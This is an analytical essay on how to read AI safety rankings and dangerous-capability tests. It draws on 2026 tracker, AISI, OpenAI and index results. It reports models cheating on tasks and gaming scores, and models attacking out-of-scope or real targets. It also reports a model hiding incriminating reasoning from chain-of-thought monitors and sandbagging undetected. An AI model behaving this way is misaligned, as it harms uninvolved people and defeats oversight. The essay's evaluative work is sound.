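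The latest public tracker of agent safety has no single winner. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on 2 December that the security company Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker had found large differences between leading models, with open-weight models doing worst. *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* (Fakti.bg) gives results for two of the tracker's 17 criteria. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of cheating to get a better score, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate listed, 62.8%. Attacks that try to change a model's behaviour had their lowest listed success rate, 2.3%, against another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon. So a buyer can't judge even one developer's models from a single criterion.

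### Does better behaviour make up for greater power?

A more capable system can do more damage when it misbehaves. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. But Astra was also OpenAI's first model to reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

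Halving the number of incidents lowers the total harm only if the average damage per incident less than doubles. For example, if an older model oversteps its task twice in 10,000 tasks and does $5,000 of damage each time, while a newer one does so once and does $20,000 of damage, the newer model behaves better but its expected damage per 10,000 tasks rises from $10,000 to $20,000. A company may also give a better model more tasks and wider access, which creates more opportunities for harm. Nobody has published the figures needed for this calculation for Astra. OpenAI strengthened its protections because of the model's new abilities, and these protections could reduce the damage.

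Misbehaviour may also have become harder to detect. OpenAI found that Astra has more control than Sol over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to underperform without getting caught, it succeeded. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests where the model is told to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often overall. Still, if a monitor relies on written reasoning, a drop in flags could be partly due to the monitor missing more misbehaviour.

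GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the tracker's lowest cheating rate, also did best on a demanding hacking test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target systems in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

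The models had easier conditions than real attackers often face. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is inclined to attack anything. But if such a model did overstep its task, it could do much more harm than a weaker model that cheats more often. Testing 25 scenarios also leaves many situations untested.

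### A clear winner in AISI's simulations

AISI has also tested how often models launch attacks that nobody asked for. It gave models hard cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment and checked whether they also attacked uninvolved software providers. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder tampers with software that other people will install, so one success can harm many victims. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports complete supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of runs with GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol and none with GPT-5.5.

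Sol clearly behaved better on this test than Astra, the other newer model. If AISI ran each model the same number of times, the smallest number of runs that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. If both models were equally likely to attack, a gap at least that large would occur about 6 times in 1,000. Assuming GPT-5.5 also had 48 runs, its zero attacks wouldn't reliably distinguish it from Sol, with three, because a gap that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

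Sol's 6.3% would still be far too high for most uses. A security company that gave it 1,000 similar challenges, without other safeguards, could expect about 63 attacks on people unconnected to the work. Even GPT-5.5's zero could mean either that the model held back or that it lacked the skill to complete an attack.

The rates apply to the models under AISI's test conditions. AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity and based the scenarios on recent incidents. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI's report, adds that Astra may have misbehaved partly because it recognised the simulation. AISI still considers the behaviour concerning. Astra often reasoned about which targets were in scope and then attacked out-of-scope targets anyway. It occasionally still did so after AISI rewrote the instructions to say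 that only the listed local systems were in scope.

The comparison is complicated because Astra often asked for permission before an attack, which the other two models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks, but AISI's figures can't show how many.

OpenAI's test ranked the same two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra. Both results could be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations. Astra may have learned to respect limits in situations like those in OpenAI's test but not in situations like those in AISI's. OpenAI later added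 a warning to its system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

Models have also done this outside simulations. In July 2026, during an exercise that AISI describes as 122 runs with seven models, some models acted against real people and organisations that had no part in the test. In the most severe case, according to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people. Because one incident can show only that a failure is possible, AISI responded by building 100 varied scenarios to find out how common the behaviour is.

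Leaders on other tests have had failure rates that would be hard to accept at work. On CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 has by far the lowest cheating rate at 11%, compared with 39% for the next model, Muse Spark 1.3, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. An employee who cheated on one job in nine wouldn't keep the position just because a colleague cheated more often. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the benchmark, told IT Brew that explicit instructions, such as telling a model to do its own work, can sometimes control the problem. An 11% rate without such instructions might therefore be much lower with them, which a buyer can test.

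Even the order at the top is uncertain on AISI's cyber evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated least of the five models, but still in 7.8% of runs, or about one in 13. Claude Opus 4.7 was next with 9.1%, and GPT-5.4 cheated most, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%). If every model had 475 runs, which is consistent with all the percentages, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.7 is only 0.7 standard errors. Its lead over GPT-5.4 is 3.1 standard errors, so it is probably real.

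### When first place is evidence of safety

A safety ranking is good evidence that one system is safer than another in a particular job if the test resembles that job and treats the systems alike. The same attackers should have the same number of attempts against each system, and no system should have been trained against those attackers. The gap between the systems' scores has to be too large to be explained by chance. Testers also have to report severe failures separately and check that each system can do similar harmless work, so that a system doesn't score well just because it is incapable. FAR.AI's comparison meets several of these conditions, so its result for the four models is informative about attacks that use public techniques.

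To conclude that the leader is safe enough, someone also has to set a limit on harm before seeing the scores. Suppose a company expects 100 million exposures a year and will accept at most 100 serious failures, or one in a million. By the rule for zero successes, it would need about three million realistic trials without a serious failure to show at 95% confidence that a system meets the limit. Few tests are nearly that large. A leader with no serious failures in 1,500 trials might still have 200,000 in a year.

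For rare and serious harms, the company therefore has to rely on other safeguards too. If the leader fails 50,000 times and a separate monitor stops 99% of the failures, 500 get through. That figure is right only if the monitor is just as good at catching failures caused by a clever attacker. If it misses half of them, 25,000 get through. Testers can find out which figure is closer by attacking the model and its monitor together.

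The company should also repeat the test when better attackers become available, even if the model and its monitor haven't changed.

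## If every system fails a dangerous-capability test, is that reassuring?

Developers hope for a low score on a dangerous-capability test. If every system scores zero, it seems that none of them can cause the harm in question. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues call this reasoning an inability argument in *Safety Cases* (2024). A developer can use it in a safety case, a structured explanation of why a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In its simplest form, the argument is that a system able to cause the harm would pass the test, so a system that fails can't cause it.

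That conclusion follows only if four premises are true:

- The test is no harder than the real threat.
- The testers got as much out of the system as a determined misuser would.
- The system didn't hold back.
- The result is recent enough to describe the systems that people can use now.

A table of zeros looks the same whether these premises are true or false, so each one needs its own evidence.

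### Tests that are harder than the threat

A system can fail a very hard dangerous-capability test and still be able to do something easier that causes serious harm.

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that a new system is dangerous, then learns its result on one of three hypothetical tests. The last two columns follow from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

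| Test | Chance that a dangerous system passes | Chance that a harmless system passes | Chance it is dangerous if it fails | Chance it is dangerous if it passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Much harder than the threat | 30% | 0% | 15% | 100% |
| About as hard as the threat | 95% | 5% | 1.3% | 83% |
| Easier than the threat | 99% | 50% | 0.5% | 33% |

A system's failure on the hardest test should barely reassure us, because most dangerous systems would fail it too. Failing the easiest test is very reassuring, but passing it is little cause for concern, since the system would still probably be harmless.

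For this reason, developers who want to show that a system is safe prefer proxy tasks, which are safe to run and easier than the harmful act. Clymer and colleagues give the example of scoring above 50% on questions about developing a biological weapon. A system that can't answer the questions presumably can't guide anyone through the work. Clymer and colleagues also recommend testing easier versions of each task to measure the margin of safety, which is the gap between what a system can do and what would be dangerous.

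A proxy task can no longer support the argument that systems lack a dangerous capability once they pass it. For example, AISI reports that leading models have far surpassed PhD-level experts on its biology questions. Testers then need harder tasks, and may again choose ones that are too hard.

The security company Irregular has a hacking benchmark, FrontierCyber, on which this could easily have happened. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models at four levels of difficulty:

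| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

If Irregular had used only the Elite challenges, both models would have scored zero, hiding the large difference between them. Sol's scores hardly change from Easy to Hard, which suggests the levels don't closely match how hard the challenges are for a model.

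A test can also be too hard because the system has to do everything alone. A real criminal could do the steps that a model gets wrong, or redirect it when it gets stuck. Help Net Security reports that AISI's tests on Zero Energy, the simulated company network that both Astra models took over, did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

### A trial in which almost everyone failed

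Researchers can measure how much a model helps people by comparing people who have it with people who don't. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in a working laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet.

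Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core steps were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus not known to cause disease. Participants had to work out the methods themselves and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each person was in.

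Four people completed the core sequence with language models (5.2%), and five did so with only the internet (6.6%). These results don't show that the models had no effect, because so few people succeeded that the trial could hardly have detected a difference. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

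The internet group had five successes, so the other group would have needed 13, a rate more than two and a half times as high, for the trial's main test to be significant at the usual 5% level. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. By the sample-size formula for benchmark scores, a trial would need about 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

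The researchers had planned the trial around much higher success rates, 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. Outside experts and experienced forecasters also overestimated the success rates, with average predictions of 12% and 27%.

Measures of partial progress favoured the group with language models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without models, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4 (interval 0.74 to 2.62). They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

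When the laboratory tasks were split into 22 smaller steps, the group with language models was ahead on 21. This result isn't decisive because many of the steps follow from one another, so a few people who start well can put their group ahead on several.

The trial is fairly good evidence that models from mid-2025 didn't make novices five times as likely to succeed at this work, but poor evidence that they didn't help at all. It also doesn't measure the worst case, as Hong and colleagues point out. Participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture to one. Someone misusing a model in the real world might also have expert help or more than eight weeks. In other ways the trial was easier than real misuse would be, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to carry out the whole procedure.

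AI's effects have been larger in tests of planning. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports AISI's finding that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol (a set of instructions) for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone. Someone who can write a protocol may still fail to keep cells alive, so the two results don't contradict each other.

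### Did the testers, and the system, really try?

A misuser may be willing to spend far more on an attack than testers spend on a test. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI found that the longer a task took a human expert, the more tokens an AI agent needed to solve it. A system with a fixed token limit may therefore fail a long task because it ran out.

For its cyber time horizons, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks, and without it, the model always solved the sixth as well. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. A limit of 2.5 million would have stopped such a run about 3% of the way through, and the failure would have looked like inability. The low limit is useful for comparing models, but a failure under it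 is weak evidence of what a criminal with a few hundred dollars could do.

The Decoder reports that in AISI's tests, more computing power helped most where agents could check their own work, for instance by running an exploit. On a medical benchmark, all the models levelled off within the standard budget. Failing on a small budget is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability when the task is hacking than when it is answering medical questions.

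Testers can also weaken a system by making the test safer. AISI used to give agents internet access in some cyber evaluations because a real attacker would have it. AISI restricted that access after agents used it to act against real people, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that all the Zero Energy runs took place with the internet off. That is a sensible precaution, but a model that fails under those conditions might still succeed when it can look things up.

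A system may fail a test because it refuses the task, even though it has the ability. AISI switches off the safeguards in its cyber tests to avoid this. Sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability, is harder to detect. GPT-6 Astra sandbagged undetected when OpenAI's testers told it to, though that doesn't show it would do so without being told.

Clymer and colleagues recommend checking for hidden ability by fine-tuning the system, or training it further. Red teamers, the testers who play the attacker, complete the proxy tasks themselves, and developers train the system on these demonstrations. If the system still can't do the tasks, it probably lacks the ability. Fine-tuning also guards against poor prompting, since it doesn't depend on finding the right words.

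Fine-tuning can still miss an ability. The demonstrations may be too few or too similar, the training may go wrong, or the system may be able to do the task only by a method that the demonstrators didn't use. Clymer and colleagues add that a sufficiently advanced system might resist the training, and that researchers don't yet understand well when the method works. Testers could also compare dangerous tasks with harmless ones that need the same skills. If a model repairs security flaws expertly but can't find any when asked to attack, testers should be suspicious of its low score.

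### From no completions to six in ten

AISI's tests of simulated networks show how quickly a reassuring result can go out of date. Its simulation The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a small company network, from exploring the network to taking it over, that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. No model had completed it until April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* then reported the first completions, and in May *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a later version of the same model.

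| Model | Full completions | Average steps out of 32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May | 6 of 10 | not stated |

Opus 4.6 got halfway to taking over the network on average, but if AISI had reported only completions, it would have looked no closer than a model that couldn't manage the first step. Completions alone also wouldn't have settled which model was better, because equally good models would split three to zero about a fifth of the time.

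A simple calculation shows why 16 steps should have been a warning. Suppose that every step has the same chance of success, *q*, and that an attempt ends at the first failure. The average number of steps completed is then

*q* + *q*² + … + *q*³²,

and the chance of finishing is *q*³². To average 16 steps, a model must succeed at about 95.3% of the steps it tries, which gives it a 22% chance of finishing. To average 22 steps, it must succeed at about 97.6%, which gives it a 46% chance. Halving the failure rate on single steps would therefore roughly double the completion rate.

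Both models did worse than this calculation predicts. Opus 4.6 would have had only a 9% chance of failing all ten attempts. The shortfall could be bad luck, or some steps may be much harder than others, and a model gets stuck at the same place every time. Mythos Preview got stuck in April on another AISI simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. But the newer checkpoint solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts a month later, so even a real obstacle may not last long.

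The rise from three to six completions on The Last Ones could easily be luck (p = 0.37), but the completions on Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely. A developer therefore can't assume that one checkpoint's test results apply to the next, even if both have the same name.

AISI then built harder simulations, including Zero Energy. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as having expected the simulation "to remain a challenge for much longer".

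### How long does a failure stay reassuring?

Developers can make a rough estimate if they know the margin of safety. Let *m* be how many times longer the dangerous task is than the longest task the best systems can do reliably, and let *d* be the number of months in which that length doubles. The margin then disappears in

*d* × log₂(*m*)

months. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete doubled every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate for tasks completed with 80% reliability was 4.7 months.

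| How much longer the dangerous task is | Months left if lengths double every 8 months | Months left if they double every 4.7 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 8 | 4.7 |
| 4 times | 16 | 9.4 |
| 16 times | 32 | 19 |

These numbers aren't forecasts, since AISI warns that its curve is not a law and its figures for the longest tasks are based on only six tasks. But progress has been faster than estimated, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 going well beyond both trends. A developer who had used the November estimate to schedule a retest would have tested too late.

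Testers can't determine *m* from a zero alone, because a system that fails every task might be short of success by a factor of two or a thousand. They therefore need easier tasks or a count of completed steps to choose a retest date.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that inability arguments would be common in early safety cases but become less useful as systems grew more capable. OpenAI reached that point with Astra in August 2026, when it reported that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity based on preliminary tests. It had judged earlier models to be below that level. Once an inability argument fails, a developer has to show that monitoring and access limits would stop misuse, or that the system reliably behaves well despite its abilities.

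Those protections don't work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. AISI found that a recent open-weight model was 4 to 7 months behind the leading models on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. If today's open-weight models all fail a test that a leading model passes, their failure may be reassuring for only a few months.

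### Can these tests exaggerate the danger?

A model that passes a dangerous-capability test may still be unable to do the harm it tests for. The Last Ones had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy added automatic protection on its computers, but it had no security team either, and the misconfigured router gave the models a head start. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026), a benchmark of attacks on realistic networks, found that leading systems were far from reliable attackers. Their results varied greatly from run to run, and they left warning signs when they faced defences.

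A false alarm can also do harm, because a developer may withhold a model that would have helped companies find and repair their own security flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview, partly because GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. That comparison shows that the two models have similar abilities on those benchmarks, but it doesn't show whether those abilities are dangerous.

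The best reply to the objection is that an easy test is meant to rule out a capability. A model that can't take over an undefended network very probably can't take over a defended one. If it can take over the undefended one, the developer can no longer argue that the model is incapable and has to run a more realistic test. AISI followed this approach when it described Mythos Preview as able to attack small, weakly defended networks, said it couldn't be sure about well-defended ones, and then built Zero Energy to find out more.

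Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, who said the Zero Energy results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and he thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies unaided. The test may therefore exaggerate the danger to a bank with a round-the-clock security team but understate it for a small firm with unpatched computers.

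AISI plans to fix the network fault in the next version and start the models from two positions, one outside the network and one inside. Comparing the results would show how much the unintended head start helped.

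## When is being better than the rest enough?

Suppose that one night a clinic admits a patient who speaks only Tigrinya. No interpreter can come before morning, treatment can't wait, and the staff have three translation systems. They are going to use one of them, so they need a ranking. Even if all three make a lot of mistakes, the best one is still the right choice.

The ranking is no longer enough once the staff can also choose to use none of the three systems. If treatment can wait until morning, they have to compare the best system with using no system, and ask whether its mistakes would do more harm than the delay.

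### Adding a weak system to a fallible person

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) argues that safety benchmarks often leave out this second comparison. Its main example is LabSafety Bench, which tests whether models can spot hazards in scientific laboratories. The benchmark's makers concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy there because none exceeded 70% accuracy. Radpour objects that this treats the AI as if it worked alone. If a researcher is also watching, a hazard goes unnoticed only when both miss it.

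If the researcher catches 80% of hazards, the AI catches 70%, and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. Radpour works out three cases this way:

| Researcher alone catches | AI alone catches | At least one of them catches | Gain from adding the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 60% | 92% | 12 points |
| 80% | 70% | 94% | 14 points |
| 50% (tired, on a night shift) | 70% | 85% | 35 points |

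These are projections rather than measurements. Radpour also cites a clinical study in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%, so such gains do occur in practice.

The size of the gain depends on which hazards the AI catches. If the researcher catches 80% of hazards and the AI catches 70%, the pair could catch as few as 80%, if the AI spots only what the researcher would have seen anyway, or as many as 100%, if it spots everything the researcher misses. A laboratory that picks the more accurate of two systems could therefore end up with the less useful one. Suppose system X catches 70% of all hazards but only a tenth of those the researcher misses, while system Y catches 60% of all hazards and half of those the researcher misses. X ranks first on the benchmark but adds only 2 percentage points to the researcher's 80%, while Y adds 10.

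People may also pay less attention once they have an assistant. If the researcher and the AI miss things independently, the researcher's own catch rate would have to fall from 80% to below a third before the pair did worse than the researcher used to do alone, so the argument holds even if the researcher becomes much less attentive. It fails if the researcher drops every concern the AI doesn't share, because the pair will then catch no more than the AI's 70%. Radpour calls such correlated errors the most dangerous case and wants benchmarks to measure them, along with people's willingness to act on the AI's warnings.

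False alarms matter too, though Radpour treats them mainly as a nuisance. People will soon ignore a program that warns them at every step, even though it catches every hazard. The argument also covers only AI that gives advice. LabSafety Bench raises concerns about models that design experiments or run them unsupervised, where there may be no second check.

In the table, the AI helps the tired night-shift researcher most, with a gain of 35 points, but the pair still misses 15% of hazards, compared with 6% for a rested researcher with the same AI. If night shifts are going to continue, the laboratory should add the AI, but the gain does not justify continuing them.

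### What an average hides about nine companies

Graders can avoid rewarding the best of a weak group by setting their standard first. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) takes this approach to AI companies. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute gave seven outside experts evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and information sharing. The experts graded nine companies from A+ to F on scales that describe absolute levels of performance. Every company could therefore have earned an A, but none scored above C+.

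| Company | Average score | Overall grade | Lowest domain grade | Domains with C or better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | 5 of 6 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | 5 of 6 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | 4 of 6 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | 0 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | 0 |
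| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | 0 |

A C+ is worth 2.3 points and a B- 2.7, and the published grades fit a rule of always rounding down. OpenAI kept second place but fell from a C+ to a C, missing a C+ by only 0.02 points, so the fall may reflect a tiny change in its score. (OpenAI still has a C+ in one passage of the index, but it has a C in the table and in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.) If the institute rounded to the nearest grade instead, Anthropic would have a B- and xAI would pass with a D-.

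The grades also show how little a change in rank can mean. Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth, but its grade rose only from D to D+, and it gained one of those places because xAI's grade fell from D to F.

The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains to get the overall score. Good marks in one domain can therefore make up for bad marks in another. Existential safety covers a company's preparations for extreme risks from future AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. It is the lowest-scoring domain for each of the top three companies, and the other six companies all got an F in it.

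Anthropic's D+ in existential safety scores between 1.3 and 1.7 points, and the domain counts for a sixth of the total. If the reviewers had given Anthropic zero in that domain, its overall score would have dropped by less than 0.3, to about 2.4, and it would still have had a C+ and first place. A company with an F in existential safety and As in the other five domains would average 3.3, which is a B+.

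Conjunctive scoring requires a pass in every domain, so it could stop a nurse with one dangerous gap from passing a dosing test. Under the same rule, all nine companies would fail if the pass mark were a C, and the top three would pass if it were a D. A regulator who wants to know whether any company is ready for extreme risks would learn more from these results than from the overall grades.

Conjunctive scoring has a weakness too, because one unreliable grade can fail a company. This is a concern here because the institute admits that it often can't distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure. It relies mainly on public information and can't verify what companies say about themselves. It also can't assess some important practices, such as spending on the security of model weights, because companies rarely disclose them.

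The four companies that didn't return the institute's survey took the bottom four places. Careless companies may be less likely to answer, but not answering also leaves reviewers with less to give credit for, and answering is itself one of the indicators.

An outsider can't easily check the standards either. Reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators within each domain, not all of them graded every domain, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. The standard is absolute in that it doesn't depend on the other companies, but another panel might set a different standard for a C. Axios points out that several panel members have strong concerns about advanced AI and that the institute has long campaigned on the subject. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises companies that release open-weight models, whose users can add their own safety controls.

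These objections cast more doubt on the exact grades than on the main finding. Anthropic leads Mistral by more than two full grades, and a somewhat more lenient panel would still have found the whole industry weak on existential safety. One reviewer warned of "safety-washing", in which companies promote a product as safer than its rivals even though the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

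### Grading a system against a reference

MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops industry benchmarks, grades chatbots mostly by comparison. Its AILuminate benchmark sends a system thousands of prompts designed to draw out dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable answers in 12 categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, define a system's score *S* as the percentage of its responses that violate the benchmark's guidelines. They then divide it by the score of a reference system:

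*S*\* = *S* / *S*(reference).

Only the top grade, Excellent, has an absolute threshold. The table shows the bands, which MLCommons still lists on its website, and what they would mean with two hypothetical references.

| Grade | Rule | If the reference violates 1% of the time | If the reference violates 20% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Excellent | *S* of 0.1% or less | up to 0.1% | up to 0.1% |
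| Very Good | *S*\* of 0.5 or less | up to 0.5% | up to 10% |
| Good | *S*\* between 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.5% to 1.5% | 10% to 30% |
| Fair | *S*\* from 1.5 to 3 | 1.5% to 3% | 30% to 60% |
| Poor | *S*\* of 3 or more | 3% or more | 60% or more |

In the last column, a system would still get a Good if it gave violating answers to a quarter of the prompts, which would be 3,000 of the official test's 12,000 private prompts.

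MLCommons sets the reference using "accessible" systems, which have relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. It takes the two best performers and uses the worse of their scores. Neither of those two can have an *S*\* above 1, so at least two accessible systems always earn a Good or better, however unsafe they are.

Using the second-best accessible system as the reference also made MLCommons' first results more generous. *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists 15 systems, all from 2024. Four got Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor, and none got Excellent. One of the four rated Very Good was Google's Gemma 2 9b, which is small and open enough to count as accessible. Gemma could earn that grade only if the reference had at least twice as many violations. With Gemma as the reference, the second-best accessible system would have had an *S*\* of at least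 2 and a grade of Fair or worse.

Comparison does help when the automatic evaluator makes mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues set up their evaluator to let few bad answers through, so it wrongly flags many good ones. If those mistakes double the apparent violation rate of every system, including the reference, *S*\* stays the same. They can still affect whether a system meets the absolute bar. If the evaluator wrongly flagged one in 500 safe answers, a perfect system would have an apparent violation rate of 0.2% and miss Excellent.

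Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time, which would make the grades harder to earn. A system with 1% violations would get a Good against a 1% reference but a Poor against a 0.3% reference, although its users would face the same risk. Grades from different years therefore aren't comparable unless MLCommons also reports the reference's score. The standard also needn't rise in absolute terms, because the relative grades wouldn't change if MLCommons wrote harder prompts and every system's violation rate doubled.

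MLCommons acknowledges that a good grade means a system presents risk as low as or lower than the reference, "not that it is risk free". But Ghosh and colleagues also want the overall grade to help nontechnical people decide whether to buy or release a system. A buyer could make that decision by comparing the violation rate with a limit suited to the job. From the grade alone, the buyer knows only that a Good system is about as safe as a good small model was at the time of the test.

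### How "no worse than the last one" slips

AILuminate's reference at least comes from the best systems in its class. Standards are more likely to fall when each new product only has to match the one before it.

Drug researchers know this problem from non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new drug is at most a set margin worse than an existing one. These trials are useful when it would be unethical to give patients a placebo. Suppose a placebo helps 60% of patients, the original drug helps 70%, and regulators allow a margin of 3 points. If each new drug is compared only with the one before it, the second could help 67%, the third 64%, the fourth 61% and the fifth 58%, which is worse than the placebo.

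This is the worst case. In a properly run trial, the whole confidence interval has to stay within the margin, so a drug that is truly worse by the full margin passes only about one time in 40. New drugs can also be better than old ones. The rule allows a series of small losses to add up, but it doesn't force standards down.

The same can happen with AI models. Suppose a company's first model fails in 1% of trials, and each new model is allowed to fail up to 10% more often than the model it is compared with.

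| Number of successors | Highest permitted failure rate, compared with the previous model | Highest permitted failure rate, compared with the first model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.10% | 1.10% |
| 4 | 1.46% | 1.10% |
| 8 | 2.14% | 1.10% |
| 16 | 4.59% | 1.10% |
| 24 | 9.85% | 1.10% |

Each step is also very hard to detect. Testers would need about 163,000 trials per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1%, according to the sample-size formula for comparing two success rates. They would need only about 1,850 per model to have the same chance of detecting the difference between the first model and its eighth successor. A company that keeps its first model available for testing can therefore hold new models to a stricter standard with fewer trials.

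A company's models might get worse faster if the company benefits from each small decline, for instance because a slightly less careful model is cheaper to run or refuses fewer customers. The company could truthfully report 24 times in a row that tests had found no significant decline.

### The European Union's reference models

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and they can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter concerns only a few providers. The chapter covers what the Act calls systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control.

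Providers who sign the code have less to do if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set three conditions that the reference must meet:

1. It was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025. Otherwise, it must have been through the full risk assessment, with the provider finding its risks acceptable and sending a report to the EU's AI Office.
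2. The provider knows enough about it, including its design, abilities and safeguards. The chapter assumes this for the provider's own models. For someone else's model, the provider can rely on the same assumption if it has everything that a full assessment would need, including the model's parameters.
3. Nobody has other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

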